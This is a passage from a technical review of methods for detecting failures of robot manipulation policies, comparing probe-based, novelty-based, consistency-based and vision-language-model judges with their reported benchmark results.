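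Podolinsky and colleagues chose the pre-onset scheme for their monitor, VLA-TuG. Like SAFE, it therefore trains on correct early movements labelled as failures. This makes sense only if rollouts that will fail already look different at that stage, for example because the mug is in an awkward position.

VLA-TuG averages the activations separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the averages into a vector of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network processes these vectors over time and outputs a failure score and a predicted failure mode.

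To measure early detection, Podolinsky and colleagues plotted the share of failures with an alarm at or before the onset against the false-positive rate. They took the area under this curve up to a false-positive rate of 40% and scaled it so that a perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that gave early warnings of failures only as often as it raised false alarms would score 20. These are the results on unseen tasks:

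| Policy and test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| GR00T, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| GR00T, new combinations | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| GR00T, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| GR00T, real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

GR00T is another VLA. The three rows after LIBERO-10 come from LIBERO-X, a larger simulated benchmark. Its "new combinations" tasks mix familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, and its "new skills" tasks require a whole type of behaviour, such as stacking, that was left out of training.

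In LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's advantage over both SAFE variants is clearest on new skills. On the real robot, its difference from SAFE-LSTM is negligible. The standard deviations across the test splits were 11.6 points for VLA-TuG and 18.8 for SAFE-LSTM, and SAFE-LSTM scored higher when the researchers shifted the marked onset one second later. Both scores are close to 20, so neither monitor gave much early warning there.

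The labelling scheme made a large difference on new skills. The same network scored 39.0 with pre-onset labels, 25.5 with onset labels, 21.6 with trajectory labels and 17.0 with post-onset labels. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, however, trajectory labels gave 52.0 and pre-onset labels 47.9, a difference well within the variation between splits. With trajectory labels, SAFE-LSTM scored 30.1 on new skills and VLA-TuG scored 21.6, so the labels don't account for all the differences in score.

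These results are compatible with those of Hide-and-Seek, which allows the highest scores to occur after the failure's onset. A late alarm counts fully toward balanced accuracy but not at all toward the early-detection score.

### Predicting the type of failure

VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten failure modes is coming. The modes include acting on the wrong object, failing to grasp, dropping something, knocking something over, placing an object badly and getting stuck. This could help a robot choose a response, since a failed grasp needs a different correction from acting on the wrong object.

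Predictions of the failure mode are still rough. Podolinsky and colleagues merged rare modes, which left seven classes in LIBERO-X, and averaged accuracy over the classes so that common failures wouldn't dominate. At the time of the first alarm, the top prediction had an average accuracy of 25.5% on new tasks and 20.3% on new skills, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The correct mode was among the top three predictions 59.9% of the time on new tasks and 56.3% on new skills, compared with 42.9% for guessing.

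On a real task absent from training, the top prediction was correct 21.7% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five modes. The top three predictions included the correct mode 70.4% of the time, compared with 60% for guessing. All these figures exclude failures that raised no alarm.

### Learning from successes alone

The Progress Probes of Bhardwaj and colleagues train only on successful demonstrations. At step t of a demonstration with T steps, the label is the share of time remaining:

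remaining progress = 1 − t/T

The label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and software can compute it without human help. A linear probe learns to predict it from the activations.

During a rollout, the monitor compares the prediction with the value expected on a normal schedule, where μ is the mean length of the successful demonstrations:

score = predicted remaining progress − (1 − t/μ)

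Suppose successful attempts take 100 steps on average. At step 60, the expected fraction of the task remaining is 1 − 60/100 = 0.40. If the probe estimates that 0.75 of the task remains, the score is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. A positive score means the robot is behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set with held-out demonstrations. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score, which doesn't trigger an alarm.

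This should work well when the robot gets stuck. If the probe's output stays at 0.75, the score rises by 0.01 with every step. It should work less well for mistakes that don't delay the task. A robot that spills coffee beans while pouring may still appear to be on schedule.

The score also depends on elapsed time. At step 150, the expected remaining progress is −0.50, so the score is 0.50 even if the probe predicts that the robot has finished. A slow success can therefore cause a false alarm, and a failed rollout that runs to the time limit will get a high score partly because it is long. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare the score with a baseline that uses only elapsed time, so it's unclear how much the activations improve on it.

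### How progress compares with other signals

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probes on 600 rollouts of π0.5 in VLABench, half of them failures. They compared them with SAFE and with several other monitors, including FAIL-Detect and FIPER, which look for unusual data, and Robometer, a VLM trained to judge robot progress. The table gives the AUROC for classifying whole rollouts, for classifying individual steps as before or after the failure, and for classifying whole rollouts on unseen tasks:

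| Monitor | Trains on failures | Rollouts | Steps | Rollouts, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 |
| FAIL-Detect, activations | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 |
| FIPER, images | No | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 |
| FIPER, actions | No | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | – |

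Progress Probes came close to SAFE on whole rollouts without training on any failures, and performed almost as well on unseen tasks. FAIL-Detect performed much worse on unseen tasks, probably because activations from a new task look unusual even when the robot is doing well. Progress may generalize better across tasks, but the score also includes elapsed time, which would transfer easily to a new task.

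The probes were weaker at classifying individual steps, and they detected failures more slowly than SAFE-LSTM. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they had detected 19% of failures halfway through the episode and 64% by the end, compared with 37% and 72% for SAFE-LSTM.

The hardware results are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 20 rollouts on each of six tasks with a real arm, again with equal numbers of successes and failures. Several of the averages they print for the step-level AUROC don't match the task scores in the same table:

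| Monitor | Printed average | Mean of the six task scores | Average on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| FAIL-Detect, activations | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.70 | – |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Progress Probes have the best printed average of any monitor, but averaging the individual task scores puts FAIL-Detect ahead of them. The printed averages might come from pooling the steps of all tasks, although the caption describes them as averages across the six tasks. For unseen tasks, the printed averages match the task scores, and Progress Probes lead.

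The coffee-bean pouring task adds to the uncertainty. The probes scored 0.26 on it when it was part of training and 0.84 when it wasn't. A score of 0.26 is far below chance, so the probes usually rated steps after a failure as less suspicious than normal ones. The small visual effect of a spill might make this task hard, but it wouldn't explain why a probe did so well without training on the task. A simple misprint doesn't explain it either, because replacing 0.26 with 0.84 gives a mean of 0.82, not the printed 0.78. The individual scores are also imprecise because each task had only ten successes and ten failures.

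### What training on actions adds

To find out whether learning to predict actions improves the signal, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of progress probe on the activations of four models. They measured R², the share of the variation in progress that the probe explained on successful rollouts, and the AUROC for detecting failures:

| Source of the activations | R² | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
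| π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma, the VLM on which π0.5 is built | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Robometer, original | 0.63 | 0.61 |

(The AUROC of 0.93 for π0.5 differs from the 0.909 that they give elsewhere for the simulated rollouts.)

The action-trained model, π0.5, was best on both measures, which the researchers plausibly attribute to learning to predict actions. Unlike PaliGemma, π0.5 had also trained on 5,000 demonstrations in this simulator, so familiarity with the scenes may have helped. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Robometer still did worse than π0.5 after fine-tuning on videos from the simulator.

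A failure detector using PaliGemma's activations did fairly well, scoring 0.88, even though PaliGemma had never learned to control a robot. Much of the signal in a VLA's activations may therefore reflect what the cameras show and how much time has passed, rather than an assessment of the policy's own performance.

### Can the policy predict its own failure?

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, looked for more specific signals. They recorded OpenVLA's activations in 500 LIBERO-10 rollouts and broke them down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here at most 64 out of 2,048. A single feature is often easier to interpret than a single number in the original vector.

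A simple classifier using the features from the last 40 steps predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.81, about the same as when it used the original activations (0.80). In the first 80 steps, the AUROC was 0.68.

The researchers also tested whether the warnings came in time. They restored saved simulator states from failed rollouts and let the policy continue four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested state from which the estimated chance of success was at most 10% and stayed there. Before this point, the feature-based classifier separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. Its usefulness depended heavily on the alarm threshold:

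| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

The point of no return is a rough estimate because it is based on only four continuations per state. It also applies only to this policy, since another policy or a person might still rescue the attempt.

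Some individual features were strongly associated with failure. For example, 29 of the 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active failed, and they came from four tasks. In the examples the researchers inspected, the robot was usually almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move.

Feature 850 also had 29 failures in 30, but all of them came from the task of putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA failed at this task 88% of the time, so a feature that only detected the task would have about 26 failures in its top 30. A VLM described the feature as an open gripper approaching a pot, which is a normal part of the task, and this description didn't predict when the feature would be active. Rogers and colleagues therefore interpret such features as markers of success or failure, not causes.

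The activations came from the first layer of the network, before most of the processing that leads to an action, so the features probably describe mostly the visible scene. A motionless gripper next to a pot is a good sign of failure to any observer, and detecting it doesn't require the policy to assess itself.

### Stricter criteria for introspection

Research on language models offers a clearer standard for what it would mean for a policy to know that it is failing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

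- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would lead to a different description.
- **Internality:** the influence is internal, so the model doesn't infer its state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in this state, instead of simply turning the state into words.

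Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to language models' activations and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, often before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and didn't directly demonstrate the fourth criterion.

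The evidence from robot probes falls well short of this standard. The predictions are fairly accurate, but they come from the probe rather than the policy. Internality is also a problem because a robot's past actions change what its cameras see. A signal that appears after a missed grasp may come from the image of an empty gripper, much as a language model could notice a mistake by rereading its answer. None of these probing results shows that the policy represents that it is failing. Lindsey points out that a system could introspect without reporting it, so the lack of a report doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

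The policy may not use the information about failure that its activations contain. In examples from *SAFE*, OpenVLA and a version of π0 missed an object and continued with the placing movement instead of trying the grasp again, while the failure score that the probe computed from their activations rose above the alarm threshold.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* how to test whether a network uses information it contains. They added a concept vector at one of ten positions in a prompt, without changing the text, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three language models chose the correct position in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

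The researchers then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One group of heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped determine which position it named. Resetting the first group could suppress the report even when the other heads still supplied the position, so a network can contain information that doesn't reach its answer.

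A similar experiment on a robot would change the activations that a probe associates with failure and observe what the policy does next. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing some sparse features altered a VLA's movements, but that doesn't show that a failure signal leads to a correction. In the demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, a separate system adjusted the arm after the alarm, so the policy didn't have to use the signal itself. A more direct test would add the activation pattern for a missed grasp while the robot is holding the mug securely. If the robot then stopped and tried to grasp the mug again, that would be evidence that the policy uses the signal to control its behaviour.

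## Can unusual inputs or inconsistent actions reveal a failure without failure data?

Detectors such as SAFE learn from failed rollouts, which are harder to collect than successful ones. Most policies learn from successful human demonstrations, so their training data contains no failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Failures also vary a lot, so a detector trained on some may not recognize others. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show that a single policy trying to put a square nut on a peg can drop the nut early or late, leave it tilted on the peg, or never pick it up.

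A monitor can instead record what successful rollouts look like and raise an alarm when a new rollout differs too much. From successes alone, we can estimate how often the monitor will raise a false alarm in similar conditions, but not how many failures it will miss.

### Comparing successive action chunks

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, developed a consistency test called STAC, one half of the Sentinel monitor. They designed it for diffusion policies, which produce an action chunk by gradually turning random noise into movements. Because of the noise, the same camera images can lead to different chunks. For example, the policy may choose to grasp a mug by its handle on one occasion and by its rim on another.

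Suppose the policy predicts eight actions and executes four before predicting again. The four unused actions cover the same moments as the first four actions of the next chunk. STAC samples many chunks at each policy call and measures the statistical distance D between the old and new predictions for those moments. It then adds up the distances:

score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

The invented example below uses a simplified distance, the change in the share of sampled chunks that go for the handle:

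| Rollout | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Call 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Wavering | 90% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2.8 |
| Undecided, then commits | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Reaches for a reflection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 1, the wavering policy triggers an alarm at the third call, when its score reaches 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. In the third rollout, an even split between two good grasps adds nothing to the score as long as the split stays the same. But the score jumps when the policy commits to one grasp, even though committing is normal behaviour. Römer and colleagues found that this caused problems for STAC on tasks with several valid solutions.

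In one test by Agia and colleagues, two simulated mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of other sizes. STAC detected 99% of the failed rollouts and raised a false alarm in 6% of the successful ones. On PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

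However, a running total keeps growing, so long rollouts tend to get high scores. When Xu and colleagues tested STAC on the nut task, its alarms came after 352 steps on average, while successful rollouts took 151. Römer and colleagues replaced the running total with a sum over recent steps. On PushT rollouts from Agia and colleagues' dataset, this version of STAC had a balanced accuracy of only 0.71. The original result may therefore have come partly from the length of the failed rollouts, although the two evaluations also set their thresholds differently.

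### When the policy is consistently wrong

In the example, the policy that reaches for a reflection scores 0 because each new chunk is consistent with the previous one. An arm that stands still would also pass the test. Agia and colleagues call such failures task progression failures. In tests where they were the most common kind, STAC detected only 44% of all failures.

To catch these failures, Sentinel's VLM receives a video of the attempt so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Sentinel reports a failure if either component raises an alarm. On the same tests, Sentinel detected 93% of the failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which the researchers consider acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one.

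Sentinel was also tested on a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten successes and ten failures. STAC detected eight of the failures, the VLM detected nine, and together they detected all ten with one false alarm. The combination isn't always better. On the box task, where most failures were erratic, adding the VLM raised the false-positive rate from 6% to 13%, and there were almost no additional failures for it to find.

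Other action-based monitors detect more than contradictions. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) treats inconsistent chunks, frozen actions and aggressive random movements as provisional signs of failure when training a detector. People then label the failure times in only the most uncertain rollouts. This approach covers the motionless arm that STAC misses, but it requires some failure data. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a network that predicts failure from the action chunks and the task. Its AUROC for early detection on unseen tasks was 9% higher than that of the monitors it was compared with.

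### Scoring unfamiliar observations

FAIL-Detect, a method by Xu and colleagues, reduces each observation or action chunk to a single number and compares it with a threshold that changes during the task. The researchers tried nine ways to calculate this number. The most consistent, logpZO, uses only the observation, which consists of image features and the robot's joint and gripper state.

To train logpZO, they pair each observation O from successful demonstrations with random noise Z. A network f learns to predict the difference Z − O from points on the line between them. During a rollout, the monitor takes one step from the new observation towards the noise and measures the squared length of the result:

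Ẑ = O + f(O)

score = ‖Ẑ‖²

Xu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the observation is unlikely. A simpler interpretation is that the score measures how far Ẑ is from zero, the value expected for familiar observations. The noise Z is independent of the observation O, so the best prediction of Z from O alone is the average of the noise, which is zero. A well-trained network therefore brings Ẑ close to zero for familiar observations. If Ẑ had only two numbers, (0.1, −0.2) would give a score of 0.05 and (1.5, −2.0) would give 6.25.

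The simulated tests covered four tasks, including the nut task and a hammer handover between two arms. In half of the test conditions, the researchers raised a camera ten centimetres during the rollout. On real hardware, a two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The baselines were PCA-kmeans, which measures the distance from an observation to the nearest cluster of familiar ones, and STAC without its VLM.

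In simulation, logpZO was among the three best methods in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons, STAC in 9 and PCA-kmeans in 3. On the nut task, logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step to calculate, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which had to sample 256 chunks. Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, but these figures use whichever score did best in each test, so a developer who had to choose one score in advance could expect somewhat lower accuracy.

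Many alarms came at sensible moments, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper. But the learned scores sometimes depended on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

### Combining novelty with uncertainty

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with two networks. One has fixed random weights and converts the policy's encoding of each observation into a list of numbers. The other is trained on successful rollouts to reproduce these numbers, and its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations.

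To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 action chunks. For each future moment, it divides the space around the predicted gripper positions into cells and calculates the entropy, where p is the share of samples in a cell:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 0 bits if all the samples fall into one cell, 1 bit if half go to the mug's handle and half to its rim, and 4 bits if they spread evenly over 16 cells. Variance would be a worse measure, because two sensible grasps on opposite sides of a mug can have a higher variance than an erratic scatter around one point. Unlike STAC's score, the entropy falls when the policy settles on one grasp. FIPER adds up both of its measures over recent steps so that a brief disturbance doesn't trigger an alarm.

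The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and PushT) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They used 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real task for training and calibration. These are the averages over the five tasks, with the detection time as a share of the time limit:

| Monitor | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
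|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| FIPER, uncertainty only | 92% | 44% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, novelty only | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.09 |

FIPER had the best balanced accuracy, but it raised a false alarm in about a third of successful runs, roughly twice as often as logpZO or STAC. It would be better suited to a robot that can easily pause and check than to one that has to call a person. Römer and colleagues chose each method's time window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

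Requiring both signals greatly reduced false alarms. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm at the same thresholds, the monitor detected every failure but also raised an alarm in 95% of the successes. However, requiring both means FIPER can miss a failure when the policy consistently chooses the wrong actions in an unfamiliar scene, because the entropy of those actions stays low.

### A cheaper monitor for VLAs

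Sampling dozens of chunks at every step is too slow for a large VLA. The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* needs only the chunk that the robot is going to execute anyway and one set of activations from the last layer. It measures how far these activations are from those in the policy's training data:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the vector of activations, μ is its average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. For a single activation with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives (6/2)² = 9. The monitor calculates this separately for each action in the chunk and uses the largest value. It always starts the calculation from the same random noise, so only the observation can change the result.

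VLA-FAIL also measures the gap between the overlapping parts of successive chunks and divides it by the length of the arm's planned movement over that time. A one-centimetre gap counts as 0.1 during a ten-centimetre movement but as 1 during a one-centimetre movement, where it matters more. The monitor smooths this value over time because planned movements can also change occasionally when a policy is succeeding. Either signal can trigger an alarm.

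To evaluate the monitor, *VLA-FAIL* introduces a metric based on penalized detection time. This is the time of the first alarm as a share of the time limit, or 1 if there is no alarm, averaged over the failed rollouts. In the earlier table of ten mug rollouts, the alarms came at 15, 48 and 52 seconds out of 60, and the monitor missed one failure:

(0.25 + 0.80 + 0.87 + 1) / 4 = 0.73

Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was three out of four. The timer that always goes off at 45 seconds would have perfect precision, but its detection time of 0.75 would show its weakness. The full metric is the area under the curve of detection time against precision across all possible thresholds, and lower is better. Nobody has to mark when a failure began, so an early alarm improves the score even if it had nothing to do with the later mistake.

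The real-robot tests used six tasks and two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, with about 80 rollouts per task and policy. Averaged over the 12 task-policy combinations, the detection-time score (lower is better) was 0.25 for VLA-FAIL, 0.26 for its activation distance alone, 0.31 for FIPER's entropy and 0.41 for STAC. The consistency signal therefore added little on average, but it helped where the robot moved jerkily. With π0.5 on a kitchen task, it scored 0.17 on its own, compared with 0.33 for the activation distance. The activation distance tended to work better when the robot kept repeating the same failed action.

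The simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the detection-time score, where lower is better:

| Monitor | X-VLA, precision-recall | X-VLA, detection time | π0.5, precision-recall | π0.5, detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Consistency only | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
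| Activation distance only | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| FIPER's entropy | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The consistency test STAC separated X-VLA's failures from its successes almost perfectly but was the worst method tested on π0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found it no better than chance on π0.5, with an AUROC of 0.477. A consistency test that works for one policy may fail on another. On X-VLA, VLA-FAIL is less accurate than STAC but detects failures earlier. It adds about one millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 needs for each action chunk.

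### Does unusual mean failing?

Novelty detectors assume that a robot in an unusual situation is likely to fail and that a robot in a familiar one is not. The success rates in these experiments allow a rough test of this assumption. Imagine a perfect novelty detector that raises an alarm whenever the researchers have changed the set-up and never otherwise. The last two columns show how well it would predict failure if half of the rollouts used the changed set-up:

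| Task | Success, familiar set-up | Success, changed set-up | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 91% | 41% | 87% | 31% |
| Sort blocks | 89% | 57% | 80% | 39% |
| Stack blocks | 60% | 36% | 62% | 38% |
| PushT | 40% | 29% | 54% | 42% |
| Pass a hammer | 85% | 63% | 71% | 43% |
| Move a can | 98% | 84% | 89% | 46% |
| Assemble a frame | 77% | 53% | 67% | 41% |

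(The success rates come from Agia and colleagues for the box, Römer and colleagues for the next three tasks, and Xu and colleagues for the last three, where the change was the camera movement.)

Changes to the set-up are often harmless. In four of the seven tasks, the policy succeeded more than half the time in the changed set-up. Failures are also common in familiar set-ups, and on PushT the policy failed in 60% of the familiar rollouts. Even a detector that recognised the changes perfectly would therefore be poor at detecting failures on that task.

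Real novelty detectors can do better or worse than this imaginary one because they check each moment of the rollout. A familiar scene can become unusual once the nut has slipped, so a novelty score may still detect the failure, though only after the mistake. Some changes don't show in the first images. In the pretzel task, Römer and colleagues sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis, and the problem appeared only when the robot put the rope down and the rope sprang back.

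On the box task, three detectors that compared observations with familiar ones raised a false alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem on the real robot, where some scores with thresholds set in familiar conditions flagged nearly all successful runs in changed conditions. They argue that many of these runs were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That is reasonable if the user cares about how the robot moves, but not if the user only wants a clean table.

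The evidence is no more encouraging for VLAs. Park and colleagues tested five novelty detectors on π0.5 in VLABench and found a balanced accuracy of only 0.54 to 0.64 on the training tasks. Adding an action signal helps detect some, but not all, failures that look ordinary. *VLA-FAIL* acknowledges that its monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because the activations and actions can both look normal.

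Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, try to separate harmless novelty from failure. Their system, FIDeL, compares each camera image with successful demonstrations and marks the regions that differ. A VLM then receives the image, the closest matching demonstration image, the marked regions and a description of the task. It classifies the difference as harmless, such as a person walking past in the background, or as a failure, such as a spilled cup.

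On a new dataset of household and industrial tasks, FIDeL improved failure detection accuracy by about 17% over existing methods. In a soldering example, the VLM removed many false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. The VLM also can't find failures that look ordinary, because the system consults it only after the image comparison finds something unusual.

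## Can a vision-language model judge whether the robot's action worked?

Many systems ask a VLM about every step of the task, not only about unusual images as FIDeL does. The VLM receives the instruction, a description of the step and images from before and after it, and answers whether the step succeeded:

verdict = VLM(instruction, step, images before, images after)

If the step is "grasp the mug" and the second image shows closed fingers above a mug still on the rack, the VLM should answer "no" and give a reason, such as that the gripper closed too high. This kind of judge doesn't need access to the policy or a set of normal rollouts, so it could in principle work on any task a person can describe.

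### Telling the planner what happened

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) was an early version of this loop. Its planner was a language model that couldn't see, so other modules observed the scene and added short sentences to its prompt, such as which objects were present and whether the last action had succeeded. If a grasp failed, the planner could order another.

The experiment used eight simulated block-moving tasks, with random noise in the images and the movements. The robot's average success rate was 38% when the planner received only a list of objects. Also telling the planner whether the last action had worked raised this to 43%. Replacing that verdict with a list of the sub-goals achieved so far raised it to 51%, although the planner in that version also reasoned step by step. Such a list is more useful than the verdict when a later action undoes an earlier one,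 as when the robot knocks over the tower it is building. Scripts supplied all of this feedback, so a VLM that makes mistakes would probably help less.

### Turning successes into failures

VLMs learn mostly from web images, which rarely show a gripper missing an object by a centimetre. Recordings of robot failures are also scarce, so researchers create failures by altering successful demonstrations.

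Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025), in *AHA*, did this in a simulator. Each demonstration there is a series of keyframes, the positions that the gripper has to reach, and their software changes one thing at a time:

| Failure | What the software changes |
|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | Leaves out the command to close the gripper |
| Slip | Opens the gripper shortly after the grasp |
| Wrong position | Shifts a keyframe |
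| Wrong rotation | Turns the gripper to an incorrect angle |
| Missing rotation | Blocks a turn that the task requires |
| Wrong order | Swaps keyframes, so the robot moves a cube to a drawer before opening it |
| Wrong object | Applies the movements to a different object |

Because the software causes each failure, it can also write the correct explanation. This produced 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks. On recordings of real robots, the trained model's verdicts were correct 64% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o when given five worked examples. The trained model's explanations stay close to the seven failure types in the table, so it may describe unfamiliar failures badly.

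The VLM Guardian also checks plans. In *Scaling Cross-Environment Failure Reasoning Data for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 20,000 examples of executed steps and 11,000 examples of plans, half of them faulty. To create the faulty plans, they had a language model change an object, a location or the order of steps, or used a simple rule to delete a step or add one that contradicts the rest. Guardian must find the fault from the instruction, the plan and the first image, before the robot moves.

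About 40% of the examples use recordings of real robots. The software can't change what the robot did in a recording, so it changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a spoon into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction says to put the spoon beside the pot. The software can also keep the instruction and replace the last image with the first, so that nothing seems to have happened. A larger VLM writes out the reasoning for each example.

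The mixture of simulated and real data mattered. On UR5-Fail, a set of real-robot tests, the VLM's accuracy was 73% before this training. It was 72% after training on simulated failures alone, 68% after training on the real recordings alone, and 83% after training on both. The next table compares Guardian's accuracy with GPT-4o's on three test sets:

| Test | Guardian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, executed steps | 86% | 80% |
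| RoboFail, plans | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail, executed steps | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, plans | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA, executed steps | 85% | 79% |

The executed steps in UR5-Fail come from a policy running on its own, so they are probably the closest to what a judge would see in use. Guardian had no advantage on these steps. The faulty plans in UR5-Fail, however, come from the same procedure as the training data, which may have made them easier.

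*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on robots that successfully complete a different task from the one they were given. Its researchers paired recordings of successful actions with another instruction of the same type, such as "rotate the red block left" for a robot that rotates it right. The gripper never slips or misses in these recordings, so the judge has to compare the movement with the instruction.

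I-FailSense adds three small classifiers to different layers of a VLM. Each classifier gets one vote and the VLM's answer counts as two, so the classifiers can overrule the VLM only if all three agree. With one camera, the system judged 91% of simulated test cases correctly, compared with 68% for Qwen2.5-VL (a larger VLM without this training) and 58% for GPT-4o. It also recognized 89% of 400 failures of the kinds in AHA, although it had never trained on a missed grasp. That test included no successes, so a system that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

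On real recordings, I-FailSense scored only 56% with one camera and 62% with two. After its classifiers were trained on real examples, it scored 74% with two cameras, about the same as the untrained Qwen2.5-VL at 75%.

### Does a judge help the robot finish?

Pacaud and colleagues added Guardian to a robot system that plans with a language model. When Guardian reports a failure, the system replans or repeats the step, up to three times, and the planner receives Guardian's reasoning as a hint. On ten simulated tasks that were not in the training data, average success rose from 45% to 54%. Success rose from 7% to 31% for sliding a block to a target and from 92% to 96% for pushing a single button.

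They also ran three tasks on a real arm: putting food in a box, arranging fruit and stacking cups. In half of the runs, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working. Added up over the three tasks, the completed runs were:

| Conditions | No judge | Same VLM without failure training | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Objects moved or swapped | 9 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

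A vision-language model that judges actions inaccurately can make a robot perform worse. In normal runs, many steps succeed the first time, and a false report of failure interrupts work that was going well. When somebody keeps disturbing the scene, most runs need a correction anyway, so even an inaccurate model is useful.

The improvement over the robot without a judge may come partly from the extra attempts, because the experiment didn't include a robot that repeats steps blindly. But both judges allowed the same number of retries, so the difference between them must come from the quality of their feedback. Written reasoning helped Guardian a little. A version that gave only verdicts completed 41 normal runs and 33 disturbed ones.

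### Revising a verdict

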